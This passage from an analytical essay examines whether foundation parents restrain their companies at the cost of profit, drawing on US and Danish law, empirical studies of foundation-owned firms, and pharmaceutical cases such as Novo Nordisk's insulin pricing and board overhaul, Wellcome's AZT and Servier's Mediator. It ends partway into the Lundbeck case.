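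Schmalbeck finds little merit in these arguments. The companies pay corporate tax whoever owns them, and other rules passed in 1969 already ban self-dealing and make foundations pay out a minimum each year. As for distracted managers, he replies that a foundation's success depends partly on its investments, so concern for the business and concern for the charity can go together. That is a good answer if the charity only needs money, but the shared interest in profit becomes a problem if the charity's mission may require holding the company back. He adds that large foundations separate the staff who manage investments from those who make grants. In a nonprofit parent, this separation could leave the shares with the staff who think least about the mission.

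The 20% limit reduces a foundation's financial interest in its company but also takes away its control, so it doesn't make the foundation any better at restraining the company. The Treasury did not argue that foundations would fail to restrain their companies.

Congress did not extend the limit to public charities, apart from certain bodies that it treats as private foundations for this purpose. Public charities include churches, universities, hospitals and organisations with broad public support. Charities outside the limit can control a company indefinitely, subject to the general duties described in the Kirby case.

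In 2018 Congress also made an exception for private foundations that own all of a company's voting shares and did not buy their stake. The company must pass all its net operating income, except a reasonable reserve, to the foundation within 120 days of the end of the year. Major donors and their relatives may not work for the company or sit on its board. The company's directors and officers and major donors' relatives must together make up less than half of the foundation's board.

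This is a serious limit on board overlap, enforced by a tax, and it makes the foundation independent of the company's managers. But the exception also requires the foundation to receive all of the company's profit, so the foundation bears the whole cost of any restraint (s = 1). If the company is its main source of money, the foundation still depends almost completely on the company's earnings.

### Denmark's supervisor

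Denmark lets foundations control companies of any size but supervises the foundations. These enterprise foundations have their own law, publish annual reports and answer to a specialist supervisor in the Danish Business Authority. The law forbids them to pay board members more than is normal for the work, though Hansmann and Thomsen report that regulators have rarely stepped in to lower fees.

Denmark's recommendation on board overlap works by "comply or explain", so a foundation can ignore it but has to give its reasons publicly. In an ordinary listed company, shareholders who dislike an explanation can sell their shares or vote against the directors. A self-elected foundation board has no shareholders to answer to, so a poor explanation may only embarrass it.

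A specialist supervisor that reads every foundation's accounts is more likely to notice a breach of the charter than an American office with half a full-time position. But Danish law does not require an enterprise foundation to have a charitable purpose. If the charter puts the company first, as the Hempel Foundation's does, the supervisor might have better grounds to question directors for blocking a profitable product than for allowing it.

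### Suing a parent that does nothing

Suppose the directors of a Delaware parent learn that the subsidiary is about to launch a product that threatens the mission, discuss it, and decide not to interfere. Neither the Kirby case nor Butler-Sloss concerned a failure of this kind, so any prediction of what a court would do is partly guesswork.

The attorney general could argue that the directors had allowed a clear threat to the charity's goals. But the Delaware Supreme Court was writing about harmful *actions*, and a board that leaves its company alone has arguably not taken one. The directors would answer that they had weighed the danger against the money the mission would lose. If they had a record of the discussion and a defensible estimate of the harm, the court would probably accept that answer, even if it disagreed with their decision.

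The attorney general would have a better chance of winning a suit against the parent's directors if they owned shares in the company or worked for it. A court makes directors with such a conflict prove that a deal between the parent and the company was fair, and it might be similarly suspicious of their decision not to intervene. Directors on a fixed fee would be harder to sue successfully, because they gain nothing from letting the company release a harmful product.

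A board that never discussed the danger would be in a weaker position, since it could not claim to have weighed it. But the natural remedy is to make the directors consider the question, and they could then reach the same result. Delaware's courts can also remove a disloyal director of a charity, and the Kirby judgment treats this as a duty as well as a power. Removal would threaten directors who had betrayed the mission for personal gain, but it would be a drastic response to an honest misjudgement, and the replacements might not use the veto either.

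Courts can enforce a specific duty more easily than a broad one, such as a duty to benefit humanity, which leaves the decision with the board. Fred Kirby's charter called for at least three members and required him to fill vacancies "as soon as practicable". The court held that eleven years was far too long and that a timely suit to make him appoint members would have succeeded. Nobody brought one, and by the time of the case he had filled the vacancies with his own family. A charter that obliged the parent to block any product that failed a named safety test would give a judge a similarly specific duty to enforce.

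A court may decide even a good case too late. The Kirby siblings sued in August 1986, and the final judgment came in June 1991, more than five years after the foundation had handed over its shares. A court can issue an emergency order much faster, but the attorney general would have to persuade the judge that the product was dangerous while the company's managers and the parent's own board, who knew the most about it, insisted that it was not.

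## What does research on foundation-owned firms show?

Most studies find that foundation-owned firms earn about as much as other firms. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, reviewed evidence from 13 countries and concluded that they perform roughly on a par with other companies. This contradicts standard economic theory, which predicts that foundation-owned firms will do badly because their parents' directors receive fixed fees and are safe from shareholder votes and hostile bids, so they have little financial reason to stop managers from wasting money.

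The ordinary profits of foundation-owned firms are some evidence that their boards can control the companies. This matters for restraint because a parent too passive to deal with a wasteful chief executive would probably not stop a harmful product either. But ordinary profits don't show whether the boards would use that control at the expense of profit.

### Profits under different owners

In 1996 Thomsen compared firms drawn from Denmark's 300 largest non-financial companies, using figures for 1982 to 1992. Return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, averaged 11.4% in foundation-owned firms, 11.3% in family firms and 10.9% in firms with scattered shareholders. These differences were not statistically significant, and sales grew at similar rates. The foundation-owned firms had less debt and steadier earnings. Børsting and colleagues later studied all Danish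 foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 and found that large ones earned more on their assets than other large firms, while small ones earned less than other small firms.

Hansmann and Thomsen point out two ways in which such comparisons may overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform. First, foreign buyers often take over very profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the comparison group. Foundations refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in the comparison. Second, a foundation short of capital may invest only in its company's best projects. Suppose a company could put 100 million kroner into each of three projects, which return 15%, 10% and 6%, and that capital costs 5%. An investor-owned company does all three and earns 31 million on 300 million, or 10.3%. A foundation-owned company that cannot raise more than 100 million without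 giving up control does only the best one, so it earns a higher return, 15%, but a profit of only 15 million.

The German results are weaker. According to Thomsen's review, Herrmann and Franke found in 2002 that foundation-owned firms were slightly more profitable, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for other firm characteristics. Draheim and Franke later matched firms by size and industry and found that foundation-owned firms had significantly lower returns on equity and lower, though not significantly lower, returns on assets. In a comparison with family firms, Draheim and Franke (2017) reason that employees may gain influence where nobody owns the profits. The foundation-owned firms did use more labour than similar firms, at about the same wages.

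Investors in Germany seem to have had doubts too. Achleitner and colleagues examined 52 announcements that a foundation was changing its stake in a listed company. Share prices rose on the 22 announcements of a smaller stake but did not fall significantly on the 30 announcements of a larger one.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025). They matched listed foundation-owned firms around the world with family-owned and investor-owned firms of similar size in the same industries. Their main sample covers 296 firms, about a third of them foundation-owned, from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned firms' return on assets, before interest, tax and depreciation, was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Investors also valued them more highly relative to their assets.

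Schröder and Thomsen do not conclude that foundations are better owners, because founders give away companies with good prospects more often than failing ones, so the companies may have been better to begin with. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the results, since the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average and the older ones did better. But Thomsen's review also cites a study that compared Danish firms that changed to foundation ownership with similar firms that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. Overall, the evidence that foundation ownership does not ruin a company is stronger than the evidence that it makes a company more profitable.

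### A score for parents that behave like owners

Hansmann and Thomsen therefore studied only foundation-owned firms and asked why some do better than others. They collected about five years of figures, mostly from 2003 to 2008, for 110 Danish companies outside finance in which the parent held more than half the votes. They gave the parent one point for each of six features they expected to make its directors look at the company as an owner would.

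Most of the features have a simple rationale. If the same people sit on both boards, they are supervising themselves. Outside shareholders may complain about poor results, and a listed share price shows the parent's directors how investors value the company. A parent with several companies can compare them and could credibly sell one. A separate office makes it easier to judge the managers with detachment. No parent can score more than five, because outsiders' shares count as either listed or privately held.

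| Feature that earns a point | Share of observations | Return on assets with it | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two shared directors | 41% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Outsiders hold listed shares | 13% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| Outsiders hold unlisted shares | 29% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Parent owns more than one company | 27% | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| Parent and company have different addresses | 24% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
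| Charter has a general charitable purpose | 73% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Return on assets here means profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns. It averaged 2.9% for companies whose parents scored one point and 12.6% for those whose parents scored five.

Companies had the highest return, 9.4%, when their own directors and executives filled some seats on the parent's board but no more than a quarter of them. On an average board of six, that means one person or perhaps two. With complete overlap, the most common arrangement, the return was 4.0%. With no overlap it was 3.5%, but that figure rests on very few companies, since boards with no overlap made up only 7% of the observations. Hansmann and Thomsen conjecture that one or two shared members keep the parent's board informed while leaving it independent. This is plausible, and the same balance might help a parent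 that wanted to restrain its company. OpenAI's two boards had far more overlap than this in October 2025, when they shared most of their members.

Returns varied in a similar way with the parent's economic stake. They peaked at 9.9% where the parent owned between half and three-quarters of the equity, and fell to 3.7% where it owned everything. Outside shareholders may help keep a company profitable, perhaps by putting pressure on the parent.

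### Does the structure cause the profits?

Large companies tend to have both higher scores and higher returns, so comparing averages can mislead. Hansmann and Thomsen therefore ran regressions that controlled for a company's size, age and industry and for the year. An extra point on the index was associated with about 1.1 percentage points more return on assets, a large difference for companies that earned 5% on average. The result held when they also controlled for board size, employee representation and the presence of the founder's family.

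The finding did not hold in one important test, a regression with company fixed effects. This compares each company only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything permanent about it, such as an unusually good product or a culture left by the founder. The effect of an extra point fell from 1.1 percentage points to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hansmann and Thomsen give this result little weight because few parents changed their structure in five years, which left little variation to measure. That is fair, but it means the finding depends on comparisons between different companies.

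The researchers acknowledge that profits may shape a company's structure rather than the other way around, since a profitable company can more easily list its shares, buy other companies and pay for separate offices. They write that the gap between 6.4% and 3.8% seems too large to come only from having fewer shared directors, and warn against expecting a parent to double its company's returns by removing one shared director.

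Hansmann and Thomsen also calculated the index for 1998, where they had the data, to check the direction of cause and effect. A higher score in 1998 predicted higher returns from 2003 to 2008, whereas profits in 1998 predicted neither later profits nor a higher score. This makes it less likely that profits alone explain the structure, although they concede that a single year's profit is a noisy measure. The test can't rule out a lasting third cause, such as a capable founder who set up both a good company and a well-designed parent.

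They also looked at what attentive parents might do differently, and found that companies with higher-scoring parents changed their chief executives more often. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a change in a given year by about 1.6. The link was stronger when profits were low, but this difference was only weakly significant, and the data did not separate dismissals from retirements. If some of these changes were dismissals, the parents were willing to confront managers, which restraint also requires, but they seem to have been more willing when profits were low.

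### Charity as a profit motive

The sixth feature, a general charitable purpose, bears most directly on financial dependence. Hansmann and Thomsen award a point for it because they expect a parent with good causes to support to push harder for profit. "In effect, such foundations have a profit motive," they write. On this theory, a charitable owner wants profit at least as much as an ordinary owner does. In the inequality H > v × s × C, a charitable purpose would raise v.

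The evidence for the theory is weak. Companies with a charitable parent earned 5.4%, compared with 4.0% for the others. That difference barely passes a lenient statistical test, and it was no longer significant once the regression controlled for the other five features. Hansmann and Thomsen add that they may have measured the wrong thing, because they gave no point to a parent devoted to one cause, such as medical research, even though such a parent might care more about its grants than one free to support anything.

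Researchers disagree about whether firms perform better under charitable or family foundations. Block, Jarchow and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, studied 136 firms using figures for 2006 to 2016. The 30 firms under family foundations, which pay money to the founder's relatives, had a return on assets about three percentage points higher than the 106 under charitable ones. They suspect that people from the charitable sector lack the expertise to supervise managers. Schröder and Thomsen, however, found higher profit margins under charitable foundations than under family ones. Neither team can rule out that its result arises because founders with different kinds of company choose different kinds of foundation.

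The lower profits of firms owned by charitable foundations in Germany could result from restraint, but they could equally result from weak supervision, as Block and colleagues believe. The firms' accounts would look the same in either case.

None of these studies directly measures how much of the parent's wealth or giving depends on the one company. The closest measure in the Danish index is whether the parent owns other companies. Parents that did had more profitable companies, and Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that an owner who could sell one of its companies is less attached to it and puts more pressure on its managers. If they are right, a parent is tougher on a company when it depends on it less. That would be encouraging for restraint if the parent were also tougher on matters other than profit, but nobody has tested this.

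### Patience, debt and staff

Foundation-owned firms seem to plan for the long term. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Foundation-owned firms grew more slowly, by 4.8% a year between 2000 and 2012, compared with 6.7% for other Danish firms. One likely reason is that foundations avoid share issues and large acquisitions that would weaken their control.

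Lenders appear to like this caution. The study behind CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) used data on 411 listed companies from 2003 to 2021. According to Thomsen's 2026 review, it found that foundation-owned firms had better credit ratings, and that banks offered them lower interest rates and asked for less collateral.

A company with little debt and patient owners can better survive losing a profitable product, so these habits make restraint easier. But a company can have them without showing restraint, and low management turnover may simply mean that the board is too comfortable with its managers.

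The evidence on employees is mixed. According to Thomsen's 2026 review, Danish records show that foundation-owned firms pay higher wages and that their employees stay longer. Draheim and Franke found that wages in German foundation-owned firms were about the same as in other firms, while Schröder and Thomsen found lower labour costs per employee in their international sample. They suggest that people may accept less pay to work for a company whose values they share. During the financial crisis, the foundation-owned firms in their sample cut fewer jobs than matched firms, but the difference was only weakly significant.

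A 2026 study of parental leave may be the best-designed study of how foundation-owned firms behave. Denmark extended parents' rights to leave in 2002 for all employers at once, and Conyon, Jeong and colleagues compared how much more leave employees took afterwards under different types of owner. Thomsen reports that the increase was 1.3 to 2 weeks larger in foundation-owned firms than in comparable family firms. Because the reform came from outside the firms, the result is harder to explain by saying that good employers had always been generous. But the leave was a legal right that employees chose to use, and nothing suggests that a foundation's board ordered its company to forgo profit for it.

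### Environmental and social records

ESG scores, which rate companies' environmental, social and governance records, bear more directly on the conflict between mission and money. Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies with others matched by size and industry from 2003 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies scored higher, mainly for their environmental and social records. They kept up this work during the financial crisis and committed to larger emissions cuts after the Paris climate agreement. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports an advantage of 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points across 28 countries. Copenhagen Business School adds that companies owned by charitable foundations tended to score higher than those owned by family foundations, which fits the idea that the parent's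 purpose matters.

The sustainability paper's conclusions were more cautious in an earlier draft, in which foundation-owned firms scored higher than matched family firms but "no worse" than matched investor-owned ones. The size of the advantage therefore seems to depend on the comparison. Companies also tend to get higher ESG scores for having policies and publishing information, and a company that commits to cutting emissions may not do so.

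The larger problem is that these firms' better scores do not appear to have hurt their financial performance. Copenhagen Business School presents this as good news, and for most purposes it is. But a company that treats its staff and the environment well and earns as much as its competitors may have found policies that pay for themselves, in which case its parent could have approved all of them without having to give up any profit.

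### How much carries over

Profit figures are a poor way to detect restraint. If one foundation-owned company in ten gave up a fifth of its profit each year for its mission, its return would fall from, say, 5% to 4%, and the group's average return would fall by a tenth of a percentage point. The margin of error on the Danish index is several times larger. The finding that these firms earn normal profits is therefore consistent with either a fair amount of restraint or none. It is evidence against parents regularly making large sacrifices, unless their companies have advantages that make up for the lost profit.

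Denmark may also be an unusually good place to run a company this way. It has a specialist supervisor for these foundations, and Hansmann and Thomsen wonder whether its small business community enforces good behaviour through reputation. They think this cannot be the full explanation, since some Danish foundations do much better than others. Thomsen's 2018 review gives examples of how the form can work badly elsewhere. Local politicians dominate the boards of Italian foundations that own banks, and those banks have more bad loans and less capital than other banks. In the Netherlands, companies set up foundations to block takeovers, and managers often influence the foundation that is supposed to control them. One such foundation held 63% of the votes in the retailer Ahold, and the arrangement contributed to an accounting scandal there.

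A Danish law of 1988 let savings associations become companies under foundations, but only six of the 17 that did so survived to 2009. Some collapsed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor supervision. The law had required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board too. Parliament dropped that rule in 2011, after seeing early results from Hansmann and Thomsen's research. These foundations failed to stop reckless lending, which should be easier than making a company give up profit, because stopping it would have protected the banks' profits as well as their customers.

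Hansmann and Thomsen instead attribute the banks' difference from the brewers and manufacturers to the lack of a celebrated founder whose wishes the directors felt bound to honour. If that is right, much of what researchers credit to foundation ownership may be due to the founders, who chose which companies to give away and what values to instil in them. Thomsen accepts in his 2026 review that "good" companies may choose foundation ownership more often. Putting a charity in charge of a company with a different history would not necessarily produce the same conduct.

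The research is also thin and comes largely from one group. Thomsen estimates that work on these foundations amounts to less than 1% of the literature on other kinds of owner. The Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations help fund his research, and he holds a chair named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to the author note for Sanders and Thomsen's *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective*. There is no sign that these ties changed any result, and Hansmann and Thomsen publish the regressions that count against their own argument. But German researchers outside the group have reported less favorable figures, and the funders have more interest in whether foundations are good for business than in how often they fail their missions.

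### What a direct study would measure

A study of restraint would have to start from decisions instead of annual accounts, using a list of occasions when a company could profit from something that conflicted with its parent's charter. Researchers could not take this list from the parent, which could report the times it acted but might never have noticed other conflicts. Product recalls, court files and warnings from scientists would be better sources. Someone who did not know the outcome should judge whether each case really conflicted with the charter.

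For each occasion, the study would record what the company did, when the parent learned of the problem and whether the parent, the managers or a regulator made the decision. It would also need to estimate the harm avoided (H in the inequality) and the profit lost (C). Without an estimate of C, it could not distinguish small sacrifices of profit from large ones. It would then compare these records with the parent's votes, its economic stake and the share of its grants that depended on the company, to see whether dependent parents restrain their companies less.

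The parental-leave study suggests a way to make the comparison fair. When new evidence shows that an ingredient is dangerous, all the companies that use it find out at about the same time. Researchers could compare how quickly foundation-owned and other companies withdrew the ingredient before any law forced them to, and how much money each gave up. Interviews and board minutes might reveal plans that managers dropped because they expected the parent to object.

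Researchers might not find enough cases for such a study. Denmark has only about 100 large foundations of this kind. If each faced one serious conflict every ten years, a decade would yield about 100 cases, spread over industries as different as shipping and medicine. Regressions on so few decisions would be fragile, and researchers would learn at least as much from reading the cases one by one.

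## Have foundation owners restrained drug companies?

Drug companies are a hard test for a charitable owner, because high prices and hidden side effects hurt the patients the charity usually wants to help. Novo Nordisk and Lundbeck in Denmark, Wellcome in Britain and Servier in France all faced a public controversy while a foundation or trust controlled them. The questions for each case are what harm was at issue, what the parent could have done, what it knew, what it did, and who or what changed the outcome.

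### What the Novo Nordisk Foundation stands to lose

Novo Nordisk makes insulin, the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds its stake in the company through an investment company, Novo Holdings, which reports the stake as 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes. The foundation's articles oblige it to keep a majority of the votes, and its board has decided to hold at least 25.5% of the capital, according to the foundation's *Ownership* page. The foundation therefore has ample power over the company, and it cannot escape a conflict by selling its stake.

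The Novo Nordisk Foundation depends on Novo Nordisk less than the Carlsberg Foundation depends on its brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* values its shares in Novo Nordisk and a smaller sister company, the enzyme maker Novonesis, at 456 billion kroner. That was about two-thirds of the 694 billion that its holding company, Novo Holdings, managed at year-end. Over the past ten years, dividends from the two companies provided about half of Novo Holdings' results, and other investments provided the rest.

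Suppose the foundation insisted on something that cut Novo Nordisk's yearly profit by 1 billion kroner, about 1% of what the company earned in 2025. The foundation's share of the loss would be 281 million, less than 3% of the 10.8 billion it awarded in grants that year.

The foundation has just been through a far larger loss. The assets that Novo Holdings manages fell by 366 billion kroner in 2025, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price collapsed (Novo Holdings 2026). That is almost 34 years of grants at the 2025 rate. Yet the foundation gave away a record amount in 2025 and expected to award more in 2026. A long slump would presumably reduce the grants eventually, but the foundation could clearly afford to turn down a good deal of profit.

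It is less clear whether the foundation's mission calls for that. Under its articles, the foundation must provide a stable basis for the companies' commercial and research activities, and support medical research, diabetes care at Danish hospitals and other scientific, humanitarian and social purposes. In its charter for the companies, the foundation asks for competitive financial performance, but also for continuous improvement in social performance and an "open and honest dialogue" with stakeholders. A director could cite these documents to support either cheaper medicines or higher dividends.

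### Insulin prices in the United States

Americans with poor insurance or none may have to pay a drug's list price, and for years insulin makers kept raising theirs. Some patients rationed their insulin as a result, which can be fatal. The foundation's vision is to improve people's health, and its grants aim in part to reduce health inequity, so this harm was close to its mission.

The Senate Finance Committee (2021) found that Novo Nordisk's board had voted down a proposal to lower an insulin price. A company slide described in The Hill's *Report faults 'broken' system for insulin price spikes* listed the arguments for and against a cut. A cut would make insulin more affordable and relieve "pressure from media and Congressional hearings". But the company might lose money, and competitors might not follow. Pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that decide which drugs American health plans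 cover, might also retaliate, because they earn fees and rebates based on the list price.

The risk that a benefit manager would drop Novo Nordisk's insulin if the company cut its price was serious. The company would have lost sales and some patients would have had to change drugs, so a cut might have done less good than expected. But the company has also used this argument for Ozempic and Wegovy, where it seems not to apply. A report from Sen. Sanders's office (2024) concluded that benefit managers and health plans were not the reason for those drugs' high prices.

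The foundation had the votes to replace the directors who rejected the cut, and it was probably well informed. Its policy is to nominate two members of the company's board, and its chair and vice chair meet the company's chair several times a year. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who has chaired the foundation since 2018, ran Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016. During his last full year in the job, a company pricing analyst hoped a competitor would announce a price rise on Christmas Day, saying "that's all I want for Christmas". The Hospitalist quotes the remark from a congressional report, which found that Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly and Sanofi had raised their prices "in lockstep".

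If the Novo Nordisk Foundation had been restraining its company, Novo Nordisk's list prices would probably have risen more slowly than those of Eli Lilly and Sanofi, which no foundation controls. There is no public sign that the foundation asked for the price cut or opposed it.

Novo Nordisk's prices did eventually come down. Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, then its chief executive, told the Senate that the company had responded to calls for lower prices in 2023 by cutting the list price of one popular insulin by 65%, as BenefitsPRO's *'Stop ripping us off,' says Sen. Sanders, but Novo CEO blames PBMs* (2024) reports. But Eli Lilly had announced its own cuts first, and Sanofi made cuts too. All three had a strong financial reason to do so, because a change in the law meant that from January 2024 drugmakers could owe much larger rebates to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low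 incomes, on drugs whose list prices had risen steeply. On some insulins, they could have owed more than the price of the drug. Pressure from Congress, the public and competitors is enough to explain the cuts, whether or not the foundation played a part.

### The suspension in Britain

In March 2023, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry suspended Novo Nordisk for two years. The company had sponsored, without proper disclosure, a course that trained health professionals to set up weight-loss services. A self-regulatory body judged the course "clearly linked" to promoting the company's drug Saxenda, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*. The course left out Saxenda's risks but mentioned those of competing drugs, according to the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm's *Novo Nordisk* (2023).

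Novo Nordisk was only the eighth company in 40 years to receive this penalty, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension*. The conduct was hard to reconcile with the foundation's demand for open and honest dialogue. Novo Nordisk could also have corrected it easily, since a company can disclose its sponsorship and list a drug's risks without giving up the drug.

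Restraint was therefore easier here than with insulin prices, provided that the foundation knew about the problem. It may well not have known what a British training course contained, at least until the investigation began in 2021. By March 2023 the matter was public. The industry body ordered audits, the company improved its procedures, and it regained its membership in March 2025. Novo Nordisk's chair and chief executive kept their jobs throughout. The foundation may have demanded improvements in private, but it made no public intervention comparable to the one it made over the share price two months after the suspension ended.

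### The foundation takes over the board

Novo Nordisk's shares had been falling since mid-2024 as Eli Lilly took more of the market for weight-loss drugs. In May 2025, the company announced that its CEO, Jørgensen, would leave. In a statement the same day, *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation acknowledged that it had begun the discussions and had raised the need for an "accelerated CEO succession". It also obtained a seat for Sørensen on the company's board, at first as an observer. It cited "recent market challenges" and the falling share price.

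The new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and announced 9,000 job cuts in September. The foundation supported him but wanted most of the company's directors replaced. The board offered to add a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity. On 21 October, the company's chair, Helge Lund, announced that the two sides had failed to agree. Lund, the vice chair and five other directors would leave, so the foundation got what it wanted before shareholders had voted. Novo Nordisk (2025) said the board had called a shareholders' meeting after considering the foundation's "control of the majority of votes".

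One of the seven who left, the vice chair Henrik Poulsen, also sat on the board of Novo Holdings. Overlap between the boards was therefore not enough to keep the company in line with the foundation's wishes, or perhaps to persuade the foundation of the company's view.

The foundation's representatives gave only commercial reasons. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) set Sørensen two objectives, to help the new management regain "growth momentum" and to find a permanent chair. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) reports that Sørensen told analysts the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. He said it was "a huge failure" that the board had not adapted or stopped the company from expanding too fast. According to BNN Bloomberg, the foundation also wanted the company to focus more on the mass market and on selling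 directly to consumers. That might bring the drugs to more patients, but the foundation presented it as a way to revive sales.

The foundation could defend its intervention as faithful to its mission, since the articles require a stable basis for the company, and a company that keeps losing ground to its competitor will have less to spend on research and less to pay the foundation. But stepping in to raise profits is not restraint. The dispute shows that this foundation has the power and the will to overrule a board. It had already lost 366 billion kroner on paper without cutting its grants, so it did not urgently need money. It seems to have acted as an impatient shareholder would, even though its directors cannot keep the gains for themselves.

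The foundation also had to set aside its own rules. On 6 November, its board approved the *Novo Group Governance Principles*, which require the company to have an independent chair and bar anyone from sitting on both the foundation's and the company's boards. The principles allow exceptions that are "strictly necessary" and temporary. Eight days later, shareholders elected Sørensen, who kept his position at the foundation. In *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions*, the foundation's board explained that the need for a leader with deep experience "currently outweighs" the need for an arm's length relationship.

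This was done openly, and the foundation says Sørensen will stay for no more than two to three years. But the board that wrote the rules also decides when they apply, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Denmark's code calls for only a public explanation, and the foundation's supervisor cannot intervene in business decisions. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained from the vote without giving a reason, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Its 1.79% stake was too small to change the result.

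At the end of 2025, two of Novo Nordisk's five shareholder-elected directors were independent, according to the company's *Board of Directors* page. The company planned to restore an independent majority in March 2026. If health and profit conflict, the foundation may need to stop a plan that its own chair helped to make.

By the end of 2026, the commercial results looked better. Novo Nordisk had expected sales and operating profit to fall that year. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) reports that in November the company raised its forecast to between a 2% decline and 2% growth, helped by a new Wegovy pill. Net profit for the first nine months was 86.3 billion kroner, 14% more than a year earlier, according to Europa Press' *Novo gana un 14% más hasta septiembre y eleva previsiones anuales* (2026). It is too early to credit the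 new board with this, since a pill takes years to develop.

In June 2026 Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said she would never do what Sørensen did and that the affair had confirmed her foundation's choice to take the opposite approach (Kongskov 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). Danish foundations with similar voting power can evidently hold very different views of when to use it.

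### The price of AZT

The Wellcome Trust had a larger economic stake in its company than the Novo Nordisk Foundation has, and a purpose that pointed more plainly towards patients. Sir Henry Wellcome, who died in 1936, left his drug company to trustees who were to spend the profits on medical research. The trust owned the whole company until 1986, when it sold about a quarter of the shares to the public. (It later sold the rest of the company too.)

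In March 1987, the company's American subsidiary, Burroughs Wellcome, won approval for AZT, the first drug against HIV. A year's treatment cost between $8,000 and $10,000, which many patients could not afford. Scientists employed or funded by the American government had first made the compound and helped test it against the virus, which weakened the usual defence that a high price repays the inventor. The company lowered the price by a fifth in December 1987 and by another fifth in September 1989, to about $6,400.

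The trustees held about three-quarters of the shares, so they could have ordered a cut in AZT's price at any time. They must have known the price was a problem, because Henry Waxman, a congressman from California, had held a hearing on AZT in 1987 and newspapers around the world had reported the price. But for every 10,000 patients, a cut from $8,000 to $6,400 would have given up $16 million a year before tax, and the trust would have borne $12 million of that. The trustees could reasonably have thought that spending $12 million on medical research might save lives as well.

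The usual accounts of the price cuts focus on Congress and ACT UP, a group of AIDS activists, and assign the trustees no role. In April 1989, some ACT UP members barricaded themselves in an office at the subsidiary's headquarters in North Carolina. On 14 September, others got into the New York Stock Exchange, chained themselves to a balcony and disrupted the opening of trading. The company announced the second cut four days later.

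The protests probably mattered, given their timing, but the company also had a commercial reason to cut the price. In August, government trials had shown that AZT delayed illness in people who had HIV but few or no symptoms. This sharply increased the number of potential customers, and a company expecting to sell far more of a drug can afford to charge less for it. The trustees may also have said something in private, but if so, it was after more than two years of high prices, when any owner worried about its reputation would have wanted a cut.

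### Mediator

Servier, a French drug group controlled by a nonprofit foundation, did much worse harm and has a weaker defense. From 1976 to 2009, it sold Mediator in France for people with diabetes and high blood fats, though doctors also prescribed it widely for weight loss. About five million people took it. The drug could damage heart valves and cause high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which is often fatal. Estimates of the deaths range from at least 500, in an early calculation for the national health insurer, to about 2,000, in later expert work.

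Servier had good reason to suspect the danger. The body converts both Mediator and the appetite suppressant fenfluramine into the same substance. Servier withdrew its own drugs in the fenfluramine family in 1997, after research linked them to the same diseases. It stopped selling Mediator in Switzerland, Spain and Italy years before it stopped in France.

A criminal court in Paris found in 2021 that Servier had known enough since the mid-1990s to recognise a deadly risk and had misled patients. It convicted the company of aggravated deception and of causing deaths and injuries through negligence, and fined it €2.7 million. The court acquitted Servier of fraud. In December 2023 an appeal court reversed that acquittal, raised the fines to about €9 million and ordered Servier to repay more than €415 million to health insurers. Servier then appealed to France's highest court, the Court of Cassation.

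The foundation controlled the whole group, so it had the power to stop the sales. It is unclear what its board knew, because a company that hides a drug's nature from doctors and regulators may hide it from its owner too. But probably no one at the foundation could have overruled the company, because Jacques Servier had founded the group, arranged its ownership, and run it until his death in 2014. Formal control by a nonprofit gives patients little protection if the founder dominates both the parent and the company.

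Irène Frachon, a lung specialist at a hospital in Brest, did the most to stop Mediator. She connected her patients' illnesses with the drug and gathered the evidence. The French medicines regulator suspended sales in November 2009. It had been slow to act, and in 2021 the court fined it as well. Nothing in the public history suggests that the foundation helped Frachon or questioned the company.

Financial dependence doesn't fully explain this. Mediator was one product among many, and the eventual bill was far larger than the probable cost of an early withdrawal. A parent that cared only about its long-term wealth might have taken the drug off the market in the 1990s if it had known what the company knew. Servier's foundation seems to have lacked the information and independence it needed to act, even before it faced a choice about sacrificing profit.

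### Lundbeck and the execution drug

Lundbeck is the best candidate for real restraint among the four. The company sells drugs for brain disorders, and the Lundbeck Foundation owns 69% of it, according to Cedar News' *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). The foundation owned about the same share in 2011. Lundbeck had recently bought an American company that made Nembutal, an injectable form of the sedative pentobarbital, which doctors use for severe epileptic seizures. When another drug became scarce, American states began using pentobarbital for executions.

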